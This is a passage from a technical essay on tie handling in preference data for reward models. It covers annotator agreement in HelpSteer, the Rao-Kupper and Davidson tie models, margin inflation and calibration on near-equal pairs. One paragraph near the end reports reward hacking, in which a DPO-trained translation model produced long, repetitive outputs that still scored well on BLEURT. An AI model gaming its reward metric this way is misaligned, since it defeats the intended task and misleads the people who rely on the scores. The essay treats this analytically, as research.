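Removing the zeros did little for consistency. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw verdicts and 0.843 after they kept the three closest verdicts for each pair and dropped the pairs with widely spread verdicts. Removing the zeros then raised it only to 0.878. Part of the first gain is automatic, since discarding dissenting verdicts always raises agreement. Even so, removing the zeros discarded about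 twice as many pairs as the spread rule and brought only about a tenth of the total improvement.

In some of those pairs, one response was probably better than the other. Annotators also rated each response's helpfulness separately, and these ratings differed by at least a point in about a third of the pairs whose preference averaged to zero, or 7.4% of all pairs.

What a developer loses by deleting a disagreement depends on its cause. Zhang and colleagues classified samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, allowing more than one cause for each:

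| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

When readers want different amounts of detail, their disagreement is evidence that neither length suits everyone, and more labelling wouldn't produce a single right answer. But if one annotator missed a factual error, there probably is a right answer, and a more careful check could have found it. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, so the disagreements they studied were mostly sharper than the slight splits behind HelpSteer's zeros.

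Zeros are also unevenly spread across HelpSteer3. In the general, science and code subsets, the most common verdicts are near "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual subset, which makes up a fifth of the data, verdicts cluster around zero, so a tie filter removes a larger share of the comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, who were supplied by a different company, may have been more cautious, and that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. Neither explanation is enough alone. The company that labelled the other subsets also labelled HelpSteer2, where verdicts cluster around zero too, and the code prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

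HelpSteer3 has fewer ties overall than the Nemotron-Cascade team's rounded figures imply. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports 38,459 training pairs before removing ties and 36,299 afterwards, a loss of 5.6%. The Nemotron-Cascade team's figures, about 40,000 pairs before and 36,000 after, imply a 10% loss, probably because the first figure counts the full dataset of 40,476 pairs, which includes a validation set. For HelpSteer2, the paper's counts give a loss of 22%, the same as NVIDIA's figure.

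### Judges with no real opinion

People sometimes answer a question without having an opinion on it, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for them in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. For example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

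They attribute another 14 cases to preferences people form on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind at the time.

The 57% is a share of cases already known to be inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. It also comes from ratings of single responses, not comparisons. Still, someone who rates a greeting anywhere from 10 to 100 would probably choose between two greetings just as arbitrarily. If the form offers a tie, that person can use it, and deleting the tie removes almost no information about the quality of the responses. If the form forces a choice, the tie filter will usually keep the arbitrary verdict.

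Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but training on genuine preferences, even weakly formed ones. A developer cannot follow this advice using tie labels alone. Removing unreliable judgments can also shift the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

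### Whether weak preferences are less reliable

Some developers delete weak preferences as well as ties. This makes sense if a weak verdict poorly predicts what another annotator would say. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser tested this on HelpSteer3 in September 2026. For each annotator of a pair, the researchers checked whether the other annotators agreed on a winner and, if so, whether this annotator chose the same one. They grouped the cases where the others agreed by the average strength of the others' verdicts, where 1 means "slightly better" and 3 means "much better".

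| Average strength of the other verdicts | Held-out verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stated strength predicts agreement here, and the gap of 3.65 percentage points is too large to be chance (the 95% interval runs from 2.98 to 4.32). But NVIDIA's filtering guaranteed the two 100% figures. If two annotators say that response A is "better" and a third says that B is "slightly better", their verdicts are three points apart, so NVIDIA would have removed the pair before releasing the data. The only disagreements that remain are the slight two-to-one splits, which count as ties.

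The counts confirm this. A pair with three matching verdicts adds three cases to the audit, one for each annotator held out. A two-to-one split adds only one, because holding out either member of the majority leaves two annotators who disagree. The audit drew 7,165 cases from 2,467 pairs, so if each pair had three verdicts, exactly 118 pairs were split. The weakest group also had 118 disagreements (3.65% of 3,236).

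Every disagreement in the audit therefore comes from a tie, so the audit gives no reason to remove weak preferences as well as ties. Deleting the whole weakest group would discard 45% of the cases to eliminate 118 disagreements that the tie filter already removes.

Weak preferences may still be unreliable in raw data. NVIDIA had already discarded the most discordant verdicts, and the low kappa for HelpSteer2's raw verdicts suggests there were many. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% figures apply only when the remaining annotators agree. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which didn't filter out discordant verdicts, people repeated their slight preferences less often than their strong ones. Deleting weak preferences is easier to defend for a dataset with one verdict per pair than for one that has already combined several.

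### Missing not at random

Statistical methods for incomplete data usually assume that a value's absence doesn't depend on the value itself. For comparisons of language models, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) states this as the assumption that, among comparisons with the same context, such as the prompt, the preference label doesn't affect which ones are missing. Data that meet this assumption are "missing at random". Deleting ties violates it because the label is the reason for the deletion, so the data are "missing not at random". In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) say that responses and annotations missing in this way are a particular problem for preference learning, and suggest modelling the missing data explicitly.

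A small invented example shows what happens when easy prompts produce more ties. Judges compare models A and B on 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones:

| Verdict | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| B preferred | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Tie | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Pairs left without ties | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Discarding the ties reduces the share of easy prompts from half of the comparisons to 31% and raises Model A's win rate from 40% to 62%. Discarding 70 comparisons at random would have left the mix of prompts and the share of ties about the same.

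Giving the easy prompts more weight would restore their share of the training data, but not the discarded ties. Every remaining pair for these prompts has a winner, so the data would still not show directly that judges usually saw no difference between the responses.

In practice, the mix of prompts probably shifts less than in this example. Suppose a fifth of prompts are very easy, and the tie rate is 45% on those and 33% on the rest, close to the ratio that Tang and colleagues found. Deleting the ties would reduce the very easy prompts from 20% of the data to 17%. The loss within those prompts is more serious, since almost half of their comparisons disappear, including all those in which the judge thought both answers were equally good.

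## How dropping ties changes the size of learned reward differences

A reward model trained without ties may overstate how much better one response is than another, because the judgments that showed no difference are gone. Whether this happens depends on how judges decide to call a tie. Statisticians have two standard models of this. Dropping ties inflates reward differences under the first, published in 1967, but leaves them exactly right under the second, published in 1970.

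### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 treats a tie as a failure of perception. As Chen and colleagues recount, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot detect small differences, and so proposed a "threshold of sensory perception". Suppose the judge perceives the reward margin d plus a random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than the threshold. If the error follows a logistic distribution and the threshold is log ν, then

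P(A wins) = σ(d − log ν) = e^d / (e^d + ν)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − log ν) = 1 / (1 + νe^d)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

The tie parameter ν is at least 1. When ν is 1, the threshold is zero, ties never happen, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two responses with equal rewards tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is 50% when ν is 3.

Davidson's model of 1970 has a different starting point, Luce's choice axiom. Fang and colleagues describe this as the requirement that the relative likelihood of choosing one option over another stays the same whatever other options are present. Applied to ties, it means that adding a tie button must not change the odds of A against B, which remain e^d. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, that is, the square root of their product. Together these give

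P(A wins) = e^d / (e^d + 1 + 2νe^(d/2))

P(B wins) = 1 / (e^d + 1 + 2νe^(d/2))

P(tie) = 2νe^(d/2) / (e^d + 1 + 2νe^(d/2))

In this model ν can be anything from zero upwards, and zero gives Bradley-Terry. Equal responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), which is 50% when ν is 1. (Some authors write ν where these formulas have 2ν, as Glickman (2025) does in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, so their values are twice as large.)

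Both models make ties most likely when d is zero and less likely as the gap grows, but they differ in the share of each response's wins that become ties. With a true margin of 1 and no tie button, A wins 73% of the time and B 27%. When the button is added under Rao-Kupper with ν = 3, ties replace about 35% of A's wins and 59% of B's. When B, the worse response, wins, the judge's error usually outweighs the true difference only slightly, and the threshold turns those narrow wins into ties. Under Davidson with ν = 1, ties replace 47% of each response's wins.

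### What the surviving pairs teach a reward model

Write p_A and p_B for the probabilities that the judge picks A or B. After the developer deletes the ties, the average Bradley-Terry loss on the remaining comparisons of these two responses is proportional to

−[p_A log σ(m) + p_B log σ(−m)]

where m is the margin that the reward model assigns. The slope is zero when σ(m) equals p_A/(p_A + p_B), so the loss is lowest at

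m = log(p_A / p_B)

The reward model therefore learns the logarithm of the odds among the non-ties.

Under Davidson those odds are e^d, so m equals d no matter how common ties are. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) show in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* that Davidson's model is equivalent to a judgment in two steps. The judge first decides whether to name a winner, with a probability that depends only on the size of the gap, and then picks A with probability σ(d). Deleting ties removes the comparisons where the judge names no winner, which doesn't affect the second step. Rao-Kupper doesn't split this way, because one threshold governs both whether the judge names a winner and which response wins.

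Dividing the two Rao-Kupper win probabilities gives

m = d + log((1 + νe^d) / (ν + e^d))

When d is positive, the extra term is also positive, so dropping ties inflates the margin. Near zero, the learned margin is about 2ν/(ν + 1) times the true margin. As d grows, the extra term approaches log ν from below. With ν = 3, a small margin grows by half, a margin of 2 becomes 2.80, and a margin of 4 becomes 5.05. The proportional increase is therefore larger for small margins, although the absolute increase is larger for large ones.

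### A worked example

Suppose the true margin is 1 and evenly matched responses tie half the time, so that ν is 3 under Rao-Kupper and 1 under Davidson. The table also shows the result of assigning each tie a random winner or, equivalently, a soft label of 50%.

| | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 0.475 | 0.387 |
| Judge calls a tie | 0.415 | 0.470 |
| Judge picks B | 0.109 | 0.143 |
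| Margin learned without ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Margin learned with random winners | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The first learned margin is the logarithm of 0.475/0.109, or about 1.47. Assigning random winners to the ties gives each response half of them on average. Under Rao-Kupper, A then wins 68.3% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a margin of 0.77.

Keeping ties therefore does not guarantee an accurate margin. If judges follow Davidson's model, deleting the ties gives the correct margin, while keeping them as 50% labels with the ordinary loss gives half of it. If judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, one method gives a margin that is too large and the other gives one that is too small, but the 50% labels come closer.

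A tie rate of 50% is higher than most datasets show. The results for small margins take a simple form if t stands for the share of ties among evenly matched responses:

| Treatment of ties | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | margin × (1 + t) | margin × 1 |
| Assign random winners | margin × (1 − t²) | margin × (1 − t) |

Suppose the tie rate t is 20%, which is about the rate among closely matched chatbots in Arena data. Under the Rao-Kupper model, deleting ties inflates small margins by 20%, while picking a winner at random for each tie shrinks them by only 4%. Under the Davidson model, picking winners at random shrinks them by 20%.

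In both columns, the figure for random winners is (1 − t) times the figure for deletion, so a developer who knows the tie rate t can predict how much the two treatments will differ. But the developer can't tell from the verdicts on one pair of responses which treatment gives the true margin, because the chosen tie model defines the true margin.

The halving under Davidson is a known result in sports ratings. The Elo system used by chess federations counts a draw as half a win but has no formula for the probability of a draw. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) derives the formula that would justify this rule. If s is the expected score on Elo's scale, the implied probabilities are s² for a win, 2s(1 − s) for a draw and (1 − s)² for a loss. This is Davidson's model with ν = 1 and every difference halved. *FIFA ranking* (2022) derives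 the same relationship for the ranking of national football teams.

The 50% labels that OpenAI used for ties in WebGPT thus have a statistical basis. Under a model in which evenly matched responses tie half the time, training on these labels halves every margin. If evenly matched responses tie less often, the labels still shrink the margins, but not all by the same proportion.

### Stricter filters and split votes

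The threshold model also covers filters that delete weak preferences, if judges report preference strength according to the difference they perceive. "Slightly better" then means a perceived difference just beyond the tie threshold, and deleting those verdicts amounts to raising the threshold. Suppose a filter like Llama 3's removes 80% of the comparisons between evenly matched responses. Then ν is 9, small margins grow by a factor of 1.8, and a true margin of 1 becomes 1.78. On this account, Meta and Anthropic inflated margins more than a developer who deletes only explicit ties would.

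Ties that come from averaging several verdicts need a separate calculation. Once NVIDIA had removed the widely spread verdicts and the two-to-one splits from HelpSteer2, the three retained annotators agreed on the winner in every remaining pair. If each annotator independently picks A with probability p = σ(d), the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are

p³ / (1 − p)³ = e^(3d)

When only pairs on which three annotators agree are kept, a margin of 1 for a single annotator becomes 3. If NVIDIA had kept the split pairs and used the majority verdict, the margin would have been 1.53. The real inflation is probably smaller, because some pairs had up to five annotators and NVIDIA kept the three most similar verdicts, so a few of the remaining pairs had an annotator who disagreed. Still, deleting split votes could affect margins far more than either classical model implies for explicit ties.

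A larger margin isn't necessarily an error in this case, because three annotators who agree are better evidence than one, and a developer may want a reward that reflects their consensus. But the margin no longer predicts how often a single reader would prefer the response.

### Forced choices with random winners

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that ignoring ties biases reward margins, and it would be easy to cite them as showing that deletion does so. Their theorem is about a different practice. They assume that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie option, and that a judge who would have called a tie picks a winner at random. A reward model trained on these forced choices learns

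m = d + log((2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d)))

The extra term has the opposite sign to d, so the margin shrinks. With ν = 3 and d = 1, the formula gives 0.77, matching the result for random winners in the worked example. Liu and colleagues also show that the shrinkage never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 when ν is 3. That limit applies to the Rao-Kupper model, but under the Davidson model with ν = 1, random winners halve every margin, so the shortfall grows with the margin without limit.

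The result depends heavily on the assumption that judges choose at random. In the threshold model, a judge whose perceived difference falls below the threshold has still perceived a small difference. If the judge follows that difference when forced to choose, A wins with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the margin is correct. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, since HelpSteer2 annotators often showed a consistent preference between responses they had rated equally helpful.

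To correct the bias, Liu and colleagues treat the reward model's current margin as the shrunken one, solve the formula for the true margin, and use the result in the Bradley-Terry loss. As printed, this step seems to adjust the margin in the wrong direction. Training settles when the margin inside the loss matches the verdicts. With ν = 3 and a true margin of 1, that happens at 0.77, so the corrected margin settles at 0.77 and the reward model's own margin at 0.58. To recover 1, the procedure would have to shrink the reward model's margin instead, so that a margin of 1 enters the loss as 0.77.

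Liu and colleagues tested the correction on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using DPO. For Pythia-160M, a very small model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with ν = 5. All four accuracies they report are whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests they tested on 240 pairs. With so few pairs, a difference of seven points could be chance. A larger model, Pythia-2.8B, trained with the correction, beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons with one AI judge and 53.7% with another, excluding ties.

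Even if the gains are real, they are unlikely to come from fixing the scale. The bias described by the formula never changes which of two responses has the higher reward, so correcting it perfectly would not change accuracy. The correction may have helped in another way, such as by changing how much each pair influenced the model during training.

The data also fits the theorem badly. Anthropic had deleted comparisons at the weakest level of preference, so the dataset did not include every close case with a winner picked at random. Under Rao-Kupper, the deletion would have inflated the margins before any correction. The deletion may also explain why Liu and colleagues found so few ties when they had two language models label more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 70B labelled 847 pairs as tied, and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553.

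Liu and colleagues used these labels to compare a tie-aware version of DPO with ordinary DPO, and the tie-aware version did better as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. But they trained ordinary DPO on the same tied pairs with their original winners, so neither method discarded the ties. They name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work.

### Which model describes judges better

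In the largest comparison of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues fitted both to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties (*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2024). The average loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson.

Over that many votes, even this small gap gives Rao-Kupper a large statistical advantage. But when Ameli and colleagues replaced the single tie parameter with one for each chatbot, Davidson had the lower loss, 1.0077 against 1.0106. With 20 parameters per chatbot, the two losses were almost equal again. Both original models also predicted ties poorly, with errors above 10%, so neither describes Arena voters well in its simple form.

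Part of the problem may be that ties depend on more than the gap between the two sides. In 19,453 chess games between players rated at most 200 points apart, Glickman found that draws were more common between stronger players at the same rating difference. Similarly, Arena visitors called more ties on easy prompts.

Variation in the tie parameter ν across prompts matters much more under Rao-Kupper than under Davidson. Under Rao-Kupper, if easy prompts have a higher ν than hard ones, deleting ties inflates their margins more. If evenly matched responses tie 45% of the time on easy prompts and 33% on hard ones, small margins grow by 45% and 33% respectively. Under Davidson, the odds of a win against a loss don't depend on ν, so ν can vary from prompt to prompt without biasing the margins. The same is true of Glickman's extension of Davidson's model, which lets draws depend on the players' average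 strength.

An experiment could distinguish the two accounts more directly. Two groups of judges would compare the same pairs of responses, one group with a tie button and the other without. Davidson's model predicts the same odds among decided verdicts in both groups. Rao-Kupper predicts more lopsided odds in the group with the button, as long as judges without it follow the small differences they perceive. The experiment would test verdicts on particular responses, which are what reward models learn from, whereas the Arena results average over thousands of prompts.

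### What the calculations assume

The formulas describe a reward model that has learned the average verdict for every kind of pair, which requires plenty of data and a reward function flexible enough to represent the right margins. Real datasets usually have only one verdict per pair. A model that fitted each pair separately would push every margin towards infinity, so it has to share information between similar pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a neural network can recover true reward differences from such sparse data if the reward varies smoothly enough and the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model.

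If the reward function is too rigid to fit every pair, training trades off errors on some pairs against errors on others. Deleting ties then changes the learned rewards even under the Davidson model, because pairs that often tie are left with fewer comparisons and so get less weight in the fit.

Under the Rao-Kupper model, even a flexible reward function can't always fit the comparisons that remain after ties are dropped. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, so A's is 2 higher than C's. With ν = 3, the remaining comparisons imply differences of 1.47, 1.47 and 2.80. But a reward model gives each response one score, so the difference between A and C has to be the sum of the other two, which is 2.94, and no set of scores fits all three. The mismatch is small and can't arise when a prompt has only one pair of responses, but it affects datasets that compare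 several responses to each prompt. The formula of Liu and colleagues has the same limitation.

### How much information a tie carries

Even if deleting ties doesn't bias the estimate of the margin d, it might make the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure this precision with Fisher information, which is higher when a small change in d noticeably changes the probabilities of the verdicts. If deletion halves the information, a developer needs twice as many comparisons for the same precision.

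Davidson's model allows an exact answer if ν is known. Write c for cosh(d/2), the average of e^(d/2) and e^(−d/2). The judge names a winner with probability c/(c + ν) and then picks A with probability σ(d). The identity of the winner provides information of

1 / (4c(c + ν))

and the fact that the judge did or did not call a tie provides

ν(c² − 1) / (4c(c + ν)²)

Deleting ties loses the second quantity. Dividing it by the sum of the two gives the share lost:

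ν(c² − 1) / (c(1 + νc))

When ν is 1, this simplifies to 1 − 1/c.

| True margin | Share lost if evenly matched responses tie 50% of the time (ν = 1) | Share lost if they tie 20% of the time (ν = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 2 | 35% | 16% |

Ties carry no information, on average, about a margin that is truly zero, even though a tie seems like the best evidence that two responses are equal. This is because the tie rate peaks at a margin of zero and is almost flat around the peak. With ν = 1, the tie rate is 50% at a margin of 0 and 49% at a margin of 0.5, so counting ties barely helps to tell these margins apart. At larger margins the tie rate changes faster, and a shortage of ties becomes useful evidence of a real gap. To make up for the information lost by dropping ties, a developer would need about 13% more comparisons at a margin of 1 and 54% more at a margin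 of 2.

Fisher information measures only how well nearby values can be distinguished, and it suits large samples better than single verdicts. With ν = 1, a tie is 2.4 times as likely at a margin of 0 as at a margin of 4, so when a pair has only one verdict, a tie is decent evidence against a large margin, though it doesn't show which response is slightly better. A reward model that has learned from other pairs to strongly favour one response, for example because it is longer, could still learn from that tie.

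The percentages also assume that ν is known. Estimating a single ν for the whole dataset loses little information, because every comparison helps to estimate it. If ν could differ freely for each pair, the tie rate would give no information about d, because some value of ν could explain any number of ties whatever d was.

Statisticians have long dropped ties in the sign test, which they use to check whether one of two treatments tends to do better. They count the pairs each treatment wins and check whether the split is too uneven to be plausible from fair coin flips. Dropping the ties is sound here because, if neither treatment is better, each remaining pair is equally likely to go either way, however many ties there were.

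But the sign test tests only whether there is a difference, while a reward model has to estimate its size. Suppose judges compare two responses 100 times and record 9 wins for A, 1 win for B and 90 ties. If there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven in the 10 untied comparisons would occur about 2% of the time, so A is probably better. Without the ties, Bradley-Terry gives a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, the same as it would for 90 wins, 10 losses and no ties. Davidson's model can fit both results with this margin only if ν is very different for the two pairs. With one value of ν for the whole dataset, the 90 ties would reduce the estimated margin for the first pair.

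Many developers also delete near-ties, which are close comparisons that still have a winner. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison with reward margin d carries information of σ(d)σ(−d), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and only 0.018 at a margin of 4. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly similar rewards, because the error in the estimated margin can grow sharply when one response nearly always wins. They also point out that judges more often pick the worse response when the two are close. Near-ties therefore have noisy labels but help measure the size of a difference. A developer who keeps only lopsided comparisons learns which response is better but has little basis for estimating by how much.

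### When the size of a margin matters

Many uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot generates several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Inflating all the margins doesn't change which response is kept. Sun and colleagues argue for this reason that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough.

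Under both classical tie models, deleting ties doesn't change which of two responses ranks higher. The Arena rankings also change little. Ameli and colleagues modelled the same votes in 30 ways, including ignoring ties, counting them as half-wins and using either tie model. Any two of the resulting rankings put at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order.

Size matters when the developer uses the reward for reinforcement learning. The usual objective adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B by

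e^(d/β)

With a margin of 1 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4. If deleting ties inflates the margin to 1.47, the multiplier rises to 19, and if assigning ties random winners shrinks the margin to 0.77, the multiplier falls to 4.6. DPO trains toward the same policy, so the inflated margin directly affects the probabilities of the chatbot's responses.

A developer can offset most of this by choosing a larger β. Multiplying every margin by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5, and developers usually try several values of β anyway. But a single β can't correct inflation that varies between comparisons. With ν = 3 under Rao-Kupper, small margins grow by 50% and a margin of 4 grows by 26%. And if ties are more common on easy prompts, deleting them inflates the learned margins most, relative to the true margins, on those prompts.

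When a developer adds rewards together, dropping ties can even change which response scores higher. Suppose response A is more helpful than B by 1.0 and B is safer than A by 1.2, so B should win by 0.2. If the helpfulness data lost its ties and the safety data never had any, the helpfulness margin could rise to 1.47 while the safety margin stays at 1.2. A then wins by 0.27, even though each reward model still ranks the two responses correctly on its own measure. The developer could avoid this by rescaling the two rewards before adding them, or by training both reward models with a loss that models ties, if its model of ties fits how the judges behave.

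## Reward margins and calibration on near-equal responses

The calculations for the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models assume plenty of data on every kind of pair. In practice, a model also has to score pairs unlike any in its training data, and if the developer deleted the ties, these include pairs of equally good responses. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained only on pairs with a clear winner often strongly favoured one of two translations with almost identical quality scores.

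### How the tied pairs were made

For translation, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual language model with about 7 billion parameters, generated 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human reference. The best and worst translations were the clear pair, and the two closest in score were the tied pair. Thirty-two translations make 496 possible pairs, so the closest two usually have almost the same score. This gave about 16,000 pairs for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English, half of them tied.

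The TL;DR summarisation data consists of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Each pair had a winner but no record of how close the comparison was. The team therefore trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on all the pairs with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin for each post as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties (15% of the pairs). As a check, the team swapped the winner and loser in all of these pairs and trained again. The resulting model's summaries beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% before the swap. The difference is six of the 256 test summaries, so the original winners in these pairs carried little useful information.

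The team compared four training methods. The first used ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone. The second used ordinary DPO on all the pairs and counted the higher-scoring response in each tied pair as the winner. The other two also used all the pairs, but replaced the Bradley-Terry model inside DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, so that training on a tie made the verdict "equal" more probable. For both models, the team set the tie parameter so that evenly matched responses would tie half the time.

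The tie-aware losses pull the margin of a tied pair towards zero from either side. At a margin of 2, this pull has a strength of 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. Under ordinary DPO, the pushes on tied pairs largely cancel out if the winners are chosen almost arbitrarily, as with a coin flip.

### Margins on pairs the models had not seen

The team then tested the Chinese-to-English models on 3,980 new clear pairs and 3,980 new tied pairs. The table shows the mean margin plus or minus one standard deviation for β = 0.1. The last column compares the root mean square margin, a measure of typical size that ignores sign, on clear and tied pairs.

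| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Typical size, clear ÷ tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only, ordinary DPO | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 1.1 |
| Ties added, ordinary DPO | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Ties added, Rao-Kupper loss | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Ties added, Davidson loss | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 3.7 |

The model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs margins about as large as those it gave clear pairs. The standard deviation of its margins on tied pairs was 13.2, and a margin of that size implies a probability above 99.999% that one response is preferred. Adding ties to ordinary DPO cut the standard deviation to 4.8, but it also shrank the margins on clear pairs, so tied pairs still could not be identified by the size of their margins. Only the tie-aware losses made margins on ties much smaller than margins on clear pairs.

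Chen and colleagues also used the margins to label each test pair as a win or a tie, choosing the most probable outcome. With their tie parameter, the Rao-Kupper rule labels a pair as tied if the margin is between −0.85 and 0.85, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry preference between 30% and 70%.

| Training (β = 0.1) | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only, ordinary DPO | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
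| Ties added, ordinary DPO | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Ties added, Rao-Kupper loss | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

These results also show that a minority of extreme margins partly explains the standard deviation of 13.2. If the margins had followed a bell curve, only about 5% of ties would have fallen between −0.85 and 0.85, but 33% did. The Davidson rule uses a wider band, from −1.39 to 1.39, which corresponds to preferences between 20% and 80%, and 46% of ties fell inside it. The team says this model overwhelmingly assigns tied pairs a preference close to 0% or 100%. That seems too strong for β = 0.1, since almost half of the ties got a more moderate preference.

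The results at β = 0.1 also call for caution because the model trained on clear pairs with this setting had partly broken down. On a separate test set, its translations were about three times as long as the references, and its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was 7.2, down from 17.6 before DPO. The team calls this reward hacking because the long, repetitive translations still got high BLEURT scores. Some of the extreme margins may come from the same breakdown.

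The pattern was similar at β = 1.0, where translations were close to normal length. The standard deviation of reward margins on tied pairs was 7.9 for the model trained only on clear pairs, 2.7 when ties were added with ordinary DPO, and 1.7 when they were added with the Rao-Kupper loss. The model trained only on clear pairs recognised only 13% of ties, even fewer than at β = 0.1, and 77% of its preference probabilities on tied pairs were below 20% or above 80%.

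### Why an average margin near zero is not enough

The mean margin on tied pairs was below 1 for every model, including those with the most extreme preferences, but this is weak evidence that the models scored tied responses similarly. Each margin was the nominal winner's score minus the nominal loser's, and when BLEURT barely separates two translations, which one it ranks higher is close to chance. Large positive and negative margins then cancel out. For example, margins of +10 and −10 average zero, although each implies a preference of more than 99.99% for one of the responses. If the nominal winner were chosen at random, any reward model would have an average margin of about zero.

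Calibration is a stricter requirement. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) states it as

E[Y | q] = q

where q is the predicted probability that the judge prefers response A, and Y is 1 if the judge does and 0 otherwise. In words, if the model predicts 70% for a large group of pairs, judges should prefer response A in 70% of them. For two responses that divide forced choices evenly, the right prediction is 50%, so the margin should be zero on every such pair and not just on average.

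When judges split evenly between two responses, the average Bradley-Terry loss grows with the size of the reward margin, whichever response it favours. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.89 at 1.3 and 6.6 at 13.2.

A model can be calibrated overall but badly wrong about ties. Suppose it predicts a 99% chance that judges will prefer response A in each of 1,000 pairs. In 980 pairs, response A is clearly better and judges always choose it. In the other 20, the responses are equal and judges split evenly. Judges then prefer A in 990 of the 1,000 pairs, as predicted, but the prediction for the equal pairs is off by 49 percentage points. Detecting this error requires measuring calibration separately on near-equal pairs, which is impossible if the test data contains none.

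Even a calibrated judge can be an unsafe source of training labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* shows that a judge's errors can average out at each predicted probability and still correlate with particular features of the responses. Training on that judge's verdicts then moves the learned reward away from what people want.

The tie-aware models in the translation experiment were not fully calibrated either. Their tie parameters capped the probability of a tie at 50%, but the team labelled the closest pair for every sentence as a tie. A larger tie parameter would have fitted this data better, but the team chose the values in advance and did not tune them.

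### Task performance and distance from the reference model

Better margins on ties would be of limited use if the models translated or summarised worse. Chen and colleagues trained each kind of model with several values of β and compared task performance with KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far training has moved the model. The table gives each method's best score and the smallest divergence at which it reached that score. It omits the Chinese-to-English model that broke down.

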